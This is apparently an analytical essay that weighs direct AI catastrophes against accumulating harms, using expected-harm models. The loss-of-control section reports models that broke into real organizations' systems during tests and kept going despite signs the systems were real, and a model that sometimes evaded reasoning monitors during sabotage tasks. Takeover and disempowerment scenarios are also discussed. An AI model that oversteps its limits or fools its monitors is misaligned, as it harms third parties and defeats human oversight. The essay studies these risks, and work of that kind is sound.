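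Purpose also matters in biology. Natural selection favors pathogens that spread, and the ones that spread best are not necessarily the deadliest. A weapon designer could try to make a pathogen both contagious and deadly. In a post about its biological safeguards, Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Anthropic adds that access to the most advanced AI models could speed up such programs.

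Most human attackers have reasons to hold back, though. A ransomware gang needs victims who can pay, and a government would hesitate to release a disease that could reach its own population. The argument therefore depends mainly on the few people who want mass death, and on AI systems that would have a reason to prevent a recovery. A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, has such a reason if people who regained control would stop it from reaching its goal. This is an example of instrumental convergence.

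Intent can also make cascades worse, because an attacker can set one off deliberately. It therefore raises the expected harm from both cascades and direct catastrophes, and does not necessarily raise it more for direct catastrophes.

### Speed

People can often correct a slow harm before it becomes a catastrophe, because they have time to notice the damage, argue about the cause and change the rules. In 2002 Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because no one would have a chance to learn from the error. A fast event could also outrun defenses that would work if people had a few more weeks.

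But extra time helps only if somebody notices the harm. For decades, nobody noticed the delayed deaths after American hurricanes. Direct catastrophes can also unfold slowly. A pandemic lasts months or years, which gives governments time to limit contact and scientists time to develop vaccines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) lists measures that could make a biological attack harder or less deadly, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, improving disease surveillance, reducing indoor transmission and developing drugs that work against many viruses.

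### Biological weapons

Bengio and colleagues describe a test in which o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. A model that does well on such a test may not help someone build a weapon, so researchers also run *uplift studies*, which compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. Early studies found small effects or none. A more recent one found that AI systems without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Researchers have to use substitute tasks because a realistic test could break national laws or weapons treaties.

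Some of the best recent evidence comes from *system cards*, in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

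In June 2026, Anthropic treated its model Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. It called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models, and it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic placed the next version, Mythos 5.1, between the same thresholds, with some uncertainty. According to a review by MCNAIR, the human evaluations behind the CB-2 judgment may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

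The difference between CB-1 and CB-2 matters for the argument from size. A known pathogen could kill a great many people, but an attack that threatened humanity's future would probably require something new. The public evidence is therefore stronger for the risk of mass-casualty attacks than for the risk of existential ones.

Would-be attackers still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Developers' safeguards are another obstacle. Anthropic blocked nearly all biology questions when it launched Claude Fable 5, its general-release counterpart to Mythos 5. Specialized biological AI tools are less protected. A survey cited by Bengio and colleagues found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. Some people do try to misuse general models, though such an attempt is still far from a working weapon. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*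 (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

### Cyberattacks

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI (Smith, *Fortune*, 2025). Ten months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's own rules, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

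Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks that exploit them, without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. Evaluators can test these skills more directly than biological ones because they can safely let a model attack software in an isolated environment.

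A model with these abilities does not necessarily make successful attacks more common. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI had mostly made existing kinds of attack faster and larger, and that its effect on how often attacks happen was unknown. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. But they are at a disadvantage in critical services, because a hospital or power company needs to know that an AI tool is reliable before using it, while an attacker can accept many failed attempts.

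### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems with the necessary abilities, a tendency to use them against people's intentions, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Some experts consider extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

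In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could not yet work independently for long enough, as they lost track of their progress and failed at longer tasks. That judgment is already dated, because AI models have now worked for 10 to 34 hours at a time during security tests and broken into outside organizations' real systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases, and the company later found a fourth. In all four, the instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. OpenAI had already disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a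 separate incident in August.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of the four cases. It found two forms of misalignment. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they pursued their task recklessly even when this could do harm. In the case that worried the company most, researchers restarted the model partway through and gave it clearer signs that the systems were real. These made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous, and then the model stopped.

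Anthropic found no attempt to conceal the actions, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It concluded that the incidents were serious and more severe than any it had previously reported, but not a new kind of misalignment. It agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate.

The incidents involved all three conditions that Bengio and colleagues describe, at least in a limited form. The models had the skill to break in, they continued when they should have stopped, and people had accidentally given them the opportunity. But none of the models had the kind of goal that the argument for decisive catastrophe requires. A model whose only goal is to finish an exercise has little reason to stop people from recovering afterward.

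Reassuring test results are weaker evidence after these incidents, because Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The improvement is encouraging, but the newer models were willing to take the action only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated, so their behavior with real systems could be better or worse.

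OpenAI's evidence on Astra is also mixed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behavior about half as often as its predecessor. But Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which monitors check for signs of misbehavior. When researchers told it to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

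### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Bostrom's figure of $10^{16}$ future lives has a strange consequence. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would save an expected 100 million lives:

$$10^{-8} \times 10^{16} = 10^{8}$$

By this reasoning, a project that almost certainly achieves nothing could be worth more than a vaccine certain to save 50 million people. Nobody can measure a 1-in-100-million change in the risk of an unprecedented event, so a similar calculation could justify almost any project. The project might instead increase the risk by the same amount.

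Bostrom described a version of the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However unlikely Pascal thinks payment is, the mugger can name a reward big enough to make the expected value favorable.

One reply is that the probabilities are not tiny for AI. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century at about 1 in 10. Even a 1% chance of an event that killed everyone would mean 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations.

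The strength of this reply depends on the estimates, which are personal judgments. Surveys can collect many such judgments, but there is no record of similar events to check them against. Carlsmith's estimate is too high if his chain leaves out a point at which people could stop the process, and too low as an estimate of the whole risk if it leaves out other routes to the same outcome.

Another reply is to ignore probabilities below a cutoff, such as 1 in a million. But that cutoff would exclude a thousand independent dangers that each have a 1-in-2-million chance, even though the chance that at least one of them happens is about 1 in 2,000. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every solution has at least one of three unattractive results: minute chances of huge payoffs can outweigh a sure benefit, people must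 sometimes refuse a vastly larger payoff because its probability is very slightly lower, or we must give up the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Doubt about an argument doesn't reduce the probability of its conclusion to zero, however. Someone who is 90% sure that Carlsmith's argument fails completely, and would otherwise accept his 5% estimate, should still assign a probability of 0.5%. Averaging over uncertainty about $R$ also raises the expected harm from cascades, so this kind of averaging doesn't favor direct catastrophe over cascades.

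Comparing many speculative dangers adds a further bias, since the one with the highest estimate probably ranks first partly because somebody overestimated it. When the stakes are enormous, even a small error in the probability changes the estimated harm by millions of lives. The objection to relying on tiny probabilities is therefore strongest against arguments that depend on $10^{16}$ future people and a barely imaginable chance, and much weaker against an argument that starts from a 1% risk to people alive today, provided there are good reasons for the 1%.

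### How direct are these routes?

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as linear and first-order. Someone releases a weapon, and it injures and kills many people. Chin also notes that research on AI risk often neglects second-order effects, which result from the initial ones.

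A contagious pathogen does most of its damage by spreading, so whether every infection counts as direct harm depends on how direct harm is defined. Even if every infection counts, a pandemic would have trouble killing everyone by infection alone, because it would have to reach isolated communities and kill people who were immune.

To end humanity's prospects, a direct catastrophe might also have to destroy the systems that survivors would need. Maheshwari argues in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's *The Precipice*, that a pandemic alone may not end humanity's long-term future, but that it could lead to a permanent collapse if combined with failures to deal with other risks. The outcome would then depend partly on secondary harm and on whether societies could recover.

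The contrast with cascades is even weaker for cyberattacks. Cyberattacks kill people mainly by disabling hospitals, water supplies or power grids, so most of the deaths would be secondary effects of the break-in. OpenAI's "Critical" rating is therefore at least as much evidence about the risk of cascades as about the risk of direct catastrophe.

An AI system that escaped control fits the decisive pathway best, because it could keep choosing new actions instead of depending on one failure to cause others. But the harm it could do would depend on what it could reach. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system with access to energy grids, financial systems or cloud computing would have far more opportunity to do damage than a customer service chatbot. Much of that damage would again reach people through the failure of services they depend on. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a passive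 loss of control, in which people gradually lose control by relying on AI for so many decisions, without any system trying to take it.

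## Can smaller AI harms add up to a permanent catastrophe?

AI could also cause a permanent catastrophe without a single overwhelming event. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions from AI accumulate and weaken society's resilience, until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, where each greenhouse gas emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage. Other researchers have described related routes to permanent catastrophe, including one that involves no collapse. Critics reply that societies usually recover from disasters, and that people tend to resist or adapt before slow harms become permanent.

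### From a disturbance to a collapse

Kasirzadeh takes her method from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. A cascade starts with a *perturbation*, such as a software bug in an AI model. *Propagation* spreads the problem to other systems that depend on the model. *Amplification* follows if those systems build on the faulty output, or if the effects feed back and make the original problem worse. In a *catastrophic transition*, the whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly, as glass shatters under rising pressure. The coupled networks that Buldyrev and colleagues modeled collapse in this way.

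An ordinary cascade goes through these stages once. In the accumulative hypothesis, many disturbances from different AI systems go through the early stages, often in separate parts of society. Each leaves society a little less able to correct itself, so the next one does more damage.

She follows the process through three parts of society. In the economy, AI replaces routine mental work, and most of the gains go to people who already have the resources to adapt, so inequality grows. In politics, governments use AI for surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. In the military, AI changes the balance of power between states, and their rivalry affects which AI systems they develop. Problems in any of these areas can spread to the other two.

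Kasirzadeh illustrates how this might end with a "perfect storm" in 2040. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Universal basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resisted the taxes needed to pay for it. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments watch almost everyone, and criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids.

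Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, financial markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people so distrustful that governments struggle to restore order. AI errors that used to be minor now disrupt hospitals and communications. Countries are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

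The scenario is a thought experiment, so it gives no evidence about probability. It is also an imperfect illustration of accumulation. Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile enough society, but an attack that cuts off electricity on three continents is not modest. Many people would call it a catastrophe in its own right, and under the trigger rule everything after it would then count as direct harm. The earlier build-up still matters because it explains why governments fail to restore order, but a scenario in which the failure of one bank brought down the same world would illustrate accumulation better.

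### When does damage accumulate?

Small harms build up only if they arrive faster than people can repair them. A toy model shows what this depends on. Let $D_t$ be the resilience that a society has lost by year $t$, $d$ the new damage each year, and $r$ the share of the existing damage that people repair each year:

$$D_{t+1} = (1-r)\,D_t + d$$

If AI does $d$ points of new damage a year and people repair a fraction $r$ of the accumulated damage each year, the total levels off at $d/r$. Suppose $d$ is 5 and society collapses when the total reaches 60. If people repair 20% of the damage each year, the total levels off at 25 and society never collapses. If they repair only 5%, the total heads towards 100 and passes 60 in the eighteenth year, even though AI still does only 5 points of new damage a year.

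A long list of AI harms is therefore weak evidence for the accumulative hypothesis. It matters more whether those harms also reduce $r$, society's ability to repair the damage.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives the most detailed argument that they could. A polycrisis is a group of crises that do more harm together than they would separately. His model makes three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, interactions between them will make the total much worse than the sum of its parts, and the total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. The second claim can be written as

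$$H(1, 2, \dots, n) \gg H(1) + H(2) + \dots + H(n)$$

Here the left side is the harm that all $n$ problems do together, and $H(i)$ is the harm that problem $i$ would do alone.

The harms on his list include cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. He describes four ways in which they could weaken society's response to all the others:

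- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest, which makes it harder for governments to act.
- Dealing with one emergency uses up money and staff that another might need. During the Covid pandemic, British hospitals had little spare capacity at the worst times, and a series of disasters can leave people too exhausted or defeatist to respond well.
- Rich and powerful people can pay for private hospitals and gated communities, so they may be slow to notice problems or have little reason to fix them.
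- Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what has gone wrong.

The Synnovis attack is a small-scale example of the second of these, because the hospitals' emergency use of O-type blood drained a reserve that the whole country needed.

Bales also assumes three things about the coming decades. The first is that power stays divided among many people and institutions, so nobody can ignore the united opposition of the rest of the world. The second is that change is slow enough for people to deal with, at least with the help of AI tools. The third is that nobody builds an AI agent like the paperclip maximizer, whose goal is insatiable. Together these assumptions rule out most of the usual conditions for a sudden AI takeover, at least at the start. The model is therefore most useful to someone who thinks a sudden takeover is unlikely and wants to know whether any existential risk remains.

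He argues only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate. He approaches AI the way NASA engineers study how a mission could fail, without showing that it will. He therefore sets aside the benefits of AI, such as better cyber defenses, and the interactions that might reduce harm. For example, a dramatic AI accident might lead to regulation that prevents other harms. This is a sensible way to look for dangers, but an estimate of expected harm would have to include what he leaves out.

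However, part of the paper's evidence is now out of date. The paper, finished in February 2025, described the hacking abilities of language models as rudimentary. Since then, models have broken into real organizations' systems during tests.

### Hazard, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk

Research on global catastrophic risk, often defined as the risk of an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, explains more generally how the world itself contributes to disaster, using four concepts. A *hazard* is an event or process that could start the harm. *Vulnerability* is how badly a system would suffer from a given hazard. *Amplification* is a process that makes the total harm much larger than the direct harm. *Latent risk* is a danger that stays dormant until conditions change.

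Three long-term trends probably make the world more vulnerable to large shocks: closer connections between countries, less diversity in areas such as crops and suppliers, and greater dependence on technology that no single person fully understands. Close connections help countries absorb small shocks, such as one country's bad harvest, but spread large ones, as in the financial networks that Acemoglu and his co-authors studied.

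AI could contribute in all four ways. It can be the hazard, as in an AI-assisted cyberattack. If many organizations use one model, they lose diversity and become more vulnerable to its mistakes. Automated systems that react to each other can amplify a failure. A hospital would create a latent risk if it dismissed the staff who know how to work without its AI system, because the harm would appear only when the system failed.

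The framework helps explain why a list of hazards is an incomplete guide to catastrophic risk. But it doesn't give the size of any of the four contributions, and the global system is too complex for anyone to map all its connections.

### Losing control without a collapse

Bales describes three ways a polycrisis could end in existential catastrophe. Only one, in which AI systems seize power, resembles the usual story about AI. He argues that seizing power would be easier in a society that had already handed many decisions to AI and could no longer organize a response. The smaller harms would then make a direct catastrophe more likely, so the accumulative and decisive pathways would be parts of the same sequence.

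In another scenario, a few people, companies or countries gain so much power that nobody can take it back. In the last, people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because anyone who refuses falls behind, until no person is really in charge. AI systems might then pursue things that are easy to measure, such as economic output, at the expense of things that matter more, such as well-being.

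Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop this last possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, and give two reasons. People can influence them deliberately by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also need people's work. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, a share that has barely changed in a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. A state that depends on its citizens' labor has a reason to look after them even if its leaders don't care about them.

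If AI does most of the work, governments and companies have less reason to serve people's interests. A government that gets its money from taxes on AI profits has less need to keep citizens healthy or give them a vote. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to those that don't, and the winners can spend their profits lobbying for fewer restrictions. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes employers more likely to use AI. All of this can happen without any AI system seeking power or deceiving anyone.

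Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people lose influence but may still live comfortably, and the economy may grow quickly. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Gradual disempowerment, unlike the accumulative hypothesis, doesn't require a collapse. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario ends with blackouts and war, whereas people could lose their influence during a long economic boom. Chin treats accumulation and gradual loss of control as a single pathway because both involve many actors and no defining event, but their warning signs would differ. Longer outages and failing institutions would point to collapse, while signs of disempowerment would appear in workers' share of income and in whether people can still overrule AI systems.

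The two outcomes of disempowerment also differ in expected harm, because absolute disempowerment could kill many people while relative disempowerment might kill nobody. Relative disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe only under a definition like Ord's, which is based on humanity's lost potential.

### Would people recover?

Many civilizations have collapsed, and humanity has survived every time. Kasirzadeh considers this objection and replies that past civilizations were far less connected than today's. Covid began in one region and soon disrupted economies, supply chains and daily life around the world, so a modern collapse could be global. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't support the claim that a collapse would be permanent, and most of the disruption from Covid did not last.

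*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the objection more precise by separating three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilization can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence. Severe disruption doesn't imply that civilization collapses, and a collapse doesn't imply extinction. Someone who predicts a permanent outcome therefore needs a separate argument for each step: how the first failure happens, how it spreads, why nobody stops it, and why the survivors cannot rebuild. Evidence for one step may not support the next. For example, models of cascades between networks describe how failure spreads, but not whether anyone can repair the damage.

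They also divide the total probability of a permanent outcome into two parts:

$$P(E) = P(C)\,P(E \mid C) + P(E \text{ and not } C)$$

Here $E$ is any of the three permanent outcomes and $C$ is a civilization-scale AI-related catastrophe. $P(E \mid C)$ is the probability that such a catastrophe leads to a permanent outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates, but made-up numbers show why the division matters. If the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 5% chance of leading to a permanent outcome, the first part is 0.5%. If people also have a 1% chance of gradually losing control without any catastrophe, the total is 1.5%, two-thirds of it from the second part. Better disaster recovery plans would do little to reduce that part.

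Rodriguez's post on the Effective Altruism Forum bears on how low $P(E \mid C)$ might be, though she considers only extinction. She asks whether humanity would die out within about a generation of civilizational collapse, which she defines as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, power, water and government, for more than six months.

| Share of people killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Her view of extinction |
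|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | none to infrastructure or climate | exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | major damage to infrastructure, severe cooling | very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary cooling | fairly unlikely |

In the mildest case, she expects food in shops and warehouses to keep some survivors alive for one to ten years. During that time they could learn to farm, fish or hunt. Between 1 and 2 billion people are already subsistence farmers. She puts the smallest population that could recover at 100 to 1,000 people. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only if the first catastrophe leaves as few as 8,000 to 80,000 survivors.

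A simple calculation supports her optimism. If survivors live in $n$ separate groups, and each group has a probability $q$ of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is

$$P(\text{extinction}) = q^n$$

If 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance rises to 45%, but this assumes that each group still has a 99% chance of dying out, which Rodriguez finds implausible for groups that large.

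The formula assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and she warns that it underestimates the risk if they are not. If there were also a 1% chance that a shared danger, such as a disease or a long worldwide harvest failure, killed all 800 groups, the chance of extinction would rise from 1 in 3,000 to just over 1%. This is another case of common-cause failure, in which a shared danger matters more than how often single groups fail.

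Her estimates are personal judgments, and she calls the work a first step. Some historical cases are also less encouraging, such as the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 well-equipped explorers died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting skills of the local Inuit. She leaves several routes to permanent loss for later work, including centuries of stagnation, a lasting dictatorship and a second catastrophe. Survivors might, for instance, struggle to industrialize again because earlier generations had burned most of the easily reached coal and oil.

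Even so, the possibility of recovery is a serious objection to the version of the accumulative hypothesis that ends in collapse, because nothing in the 2040 scenario explains why survivors could never rebuild. The objection also applies to many direct catastrophes, since a pandemic that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million alive. It is weaker for a catastrophe caused by a hostile AI system, which could keep attacking the survivors.

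The objection that societies can recover from disasters mostly doesn't apply to gradual disempowerment, because there may be no disaster to recover from. But this doesn't show that people would lose control permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people delegate decisions all the time and can usually take them back. They could keep the formal right to do so but lose the ability if nobody remembered how to run a hospital or a power grid without AI. Backup systems and trained staff would make it easier to take decisions back. Kulveit and colleagues argue that anyone who tried would lose out to competitors, but the loss of control would be global and permanent only if this kept happening everywhere.

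### Can anyone test the hypothesis?

One objection could be that small harms interact in too many ways for anyone to track, so a hypothesis about their total effect is useless for assessing risk. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage. She argues that the paperclip maximizer is a simple and elegant model but ignores how AI interacts with society. She suggests monitoring how harms combine, looking for early signs of instability, and using computer simulations to refine the hypothesis.

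Kasirzadeh's reply shows that the subject is worth studying, but a realistic description can still be untestable. She doesn't say how much disruption would bring society near the threshold, and she leaves the method for determining that to other work. Without a specified threshold, a quiet decade wouldn't count against the hypothesis, because resilience could have been declining all along. She acknowledges that researchers still need ways to tell when disruptions become critical and to calculate how smaller risks combine.

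She also argues that the accumulative hypothesis is not inherently harder to believe than the decisive one. That may be true, but it doesn't make the two equally likely. The decisive hypothesis has a similar weakness, since nobody can observe an AI takeover before it happens.

Parts of each argument are easier to test than the whole. Gradual disempowerment predicts that workers' share of income will fall far as AI takes over their work. If that share stayed near 60% while AI did much of today's paid work, the economic part of the argument would look wrong. For hazards in general, Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring how often people detect a specified danger in time, how often they then stop it, and how often essential services recover from a disruption. They warn that recovering well from local incidents would not directly show how well people would recover from a global one.

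### Would people let it happen?

The most direct published criticism is the philosopher Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes the danger worse and ignores feedback that would limit it. In their scenarios, he writes, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He calls this technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society follows.

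In his view, people's response to AI will depend on what they believe about it as well as on what it does. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, fear of AI could lead people to organize against it long before the harms they fear happen. Countries might adopt AI at different speeds, and some might reverse course.

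Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path includes temporary recoveries, and citizens resist surveillance in her account of politics. Kulveit and colleagues consider that people might use the state to protect their economic power, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to change both policy and public opinion. So both include resistance but expect it to fail. Jedlička's better point is that neither has shown why it would keep failing.

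However, he thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a "social singularity", and that major conflict could accompany the spread of AI. Resistance might prevent a slow loss of control and still lead to violence. He also claims the gradual scenarios are unlikely to happen exactly as described, but this is true of almost any detailed scenario, so it is weak evidence about the broader risk.

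Institutions have adapted to dangerous technology before. Sienicki and Sienicki give the examples of aviation, nuclear energy and medicine, which all developed safety standards and regulators. They add that institutions can improve and still fall behind if AI capabilities grow faster. In the toy model, adaptation increases $r$ or reduces $d$, while the interactions that Bales describes reduce $r$. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

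### Which links have evidence?

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish observed mechanisms from plausible extrapolations and from existential outcomes. The table applies a similar distinction to the steps in the two arguments.

| Step | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI contributes to separate harms | AI-assisted break-ins, small outages | observed |
| Harm spreads to organizations that depend on the victim | NotPetya, Synnovis | observed, mostly without AI |
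| One harm weakens the response to the next | strain on hospitals during Covid, research on disaster fatigue | observed elsewhere, not measured for AI |
| A modest trigger brings down a weakened system | network models, the 2008 financial crisis | modeled, with one disputed large case |
| Critical systems collapse worldwide | none | speculative |
| The collapse is permanent | none; Rodriguez thinks that extinction is unlikely to follow directly | speculative |
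| Competition leads people to hand decisions to AI | commercial incentives to automate | plausible extrapolation |
| People permanently lose their influence | none | speculative |

How one harm affects the response to the next is probably the most practical step to study, because researchers can observe it without a catastrophe. They could compare how long hospitals or power companies take to recover from a first cyberattack and from another soon afterward. If recovery got slower each time, even though the attacks were no worse, that would be early evidence that damage was accumulating.

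## How can the two kinds of harm be ranked on one scale?

A famine after a nuclear war, a five-week halt at a carmaker and a slow loss of political influence have little in common, so ranking them requires a single scale. The usual one is expected harm. Splitting each event's harm into a direct part $D_i$ and a secondary part $C_i$ gives

$$E[H] = \sum_i p_i\,(D_i + C_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of event $i$ over a fixed period. Changing one tiny probability that nobody can measure can reverse the ranking.

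### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that over the next ten years there is a 0.5% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 20 million people by infection and another 30 million through hunger, untreated illness and other indirect effects. Suppose there is also a 20% chance of an infrastructure failure. For example, a faulty AI controller might open the gates of a large dam, drowning 1,000 people and cutting off power to hospitals and water plants, which kills another 49,000.

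| Event | Probability | Direct deaths | Secondary deaths | Expected direct deaths | Expected secondary deaths | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 0.5% | 20 million | 30 million | 100,000 | 150,000 | 250,000 |
| Infrastructure failure | 20% | 1,000 | 49,000 | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Both | | | | 100,200 | 159,800 | 260,000 |

When the expected deaths are sorted by trigger, all those from the pandemic count as direct, and they make up 96% of the total. Sorting by stage instead moves the 150,000 expected deaths from breakdowns during the pandemic from direct to secondary, which raises the secondary share to 61%.

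A high amplification factor is a poor guide to where most secondary harm comes from. The infrastructure failure has a factor of 50 and the pandemic only 2.5, but the pandemic causes about 15 times as many expected secondary deaths because it is so much larger to begin with.

Under the trigger rule, the threshold for "catastrophe" can determine the ranking by itself. Under California's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, the dam disaster is a direct catastrophe too, so none of the harm is attributed to cascades. If a catastrophe must kill a tenth of humanity directly, neither event qualifies, and none is attributed to direct catastrophes.

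Counting deaths gives a score of zero to harms that kill nobody. Financial losses can be converted into deaths at an assumed rate. At $10 million per life, the $9 billion that NotPetya cost would equal about 900 deaths. Relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but permanently lose their influence, has no accepted rate. Anyone who considers it an existential catastrophe has to estimate an equivalent number of deaths by judgment or leave it off the scale.

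### One probability that changes the answer

An event with a 0.1% probability of directly killing all 8 billion people would add 8 million expected deaths and raise the direct share by stage from 39% to 98%.

Direct and secondary deaths are equal when the extinction event's probability $q$ satisfies

$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000\,q + 100{,}200 = 159{,}800$$

The solution is about 0.00000745, or 1 in 134,000. Above that probability most expected deaths are direct, and below it most are secondary.

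| Probability of the extinction event | Expected deaths from it | Direct share of all expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 40% |
| 1 in 134,000 | about 60,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 85% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 98% |

Experiments and accident records cannot show whether an unprecedented event has a 1-in-10,000 or a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of happening. Yet direct harm accounts for most of the expected harm at the first probability and only a minority at the second. Better data on the other events would hardly help. Even if the infrastructure failure were certain instead of 20% likely, the break-even probability, at which direct harm equals all the other harm, would only move from 1 in 134,000 to 1 in 82,000.

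This result depends almost entirely on the least certain number in the sum, so it doesn't show that direct harm is larger. Adding a 0.1% chance that a worldwide collapse of services kills everyone, with all 8 billion deaths counted as secondary, would lower the direct share from 98% to just under 50%. If the collapse were twice as likely as the direct extinction event, the share would fall to about a third. The pandemic and the infrastructure failure would barely affect the result any more.

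Counting future generations makes the sum even more sensitive. With Bostrom's $10^{16}$ future lives in place of 8 billion, the break-even probability for the direct extinction event drops to about 1 in 170 billion. The other entries then hardly matter unless one of them could also end in extinction.

### Two causes that make each other worse

The sum treats each event's harm as a fixed amount, whatever else happens. But harms can interact, as when the attack on Synnovis coincided with unfilled appointments at blood donor centers. Suppose that a cyberattack on hospitals and a flu outbreak would each kill 1,000 people alone, but together would kill 10,000 because the hospitals could not treat the flu patients. If both happen, how many of the 10,000 deaths should be attributed to the cyberattack?

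One way to measure the cyberattack's share of the deaths is to count those that would not have happened without it. If the cyberattack had not happened, 1,000 people would still have died, so its *counterfactual* share is 9,000. The flu's share is also 9,000 by the same reasoning, so the two shares add up to 18,000, although only 10,000 people died. Crediting each cause only with the deaths it would have caused alone undercounts instead, because it accounts for 2,000 deaths and leaves 8,000 unattributed.

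The *Shapley value*, from the branch of mathematics that studies how to divide the gains of cooperation, avoids both problems. It adds the causes one at a time, records how much the harm rises when each arrives, and averages over every possible order. For two causes $A$ and $B$ it is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(A) - 0] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(A,B) - v(B)]$$

where $v$ is the number of deaths from the causes in brackets. The cyberattack adds 1,000 deaths if it comes first and 9,000 if it comes second, so its share is 5,000. The flu gets the other 5,000.

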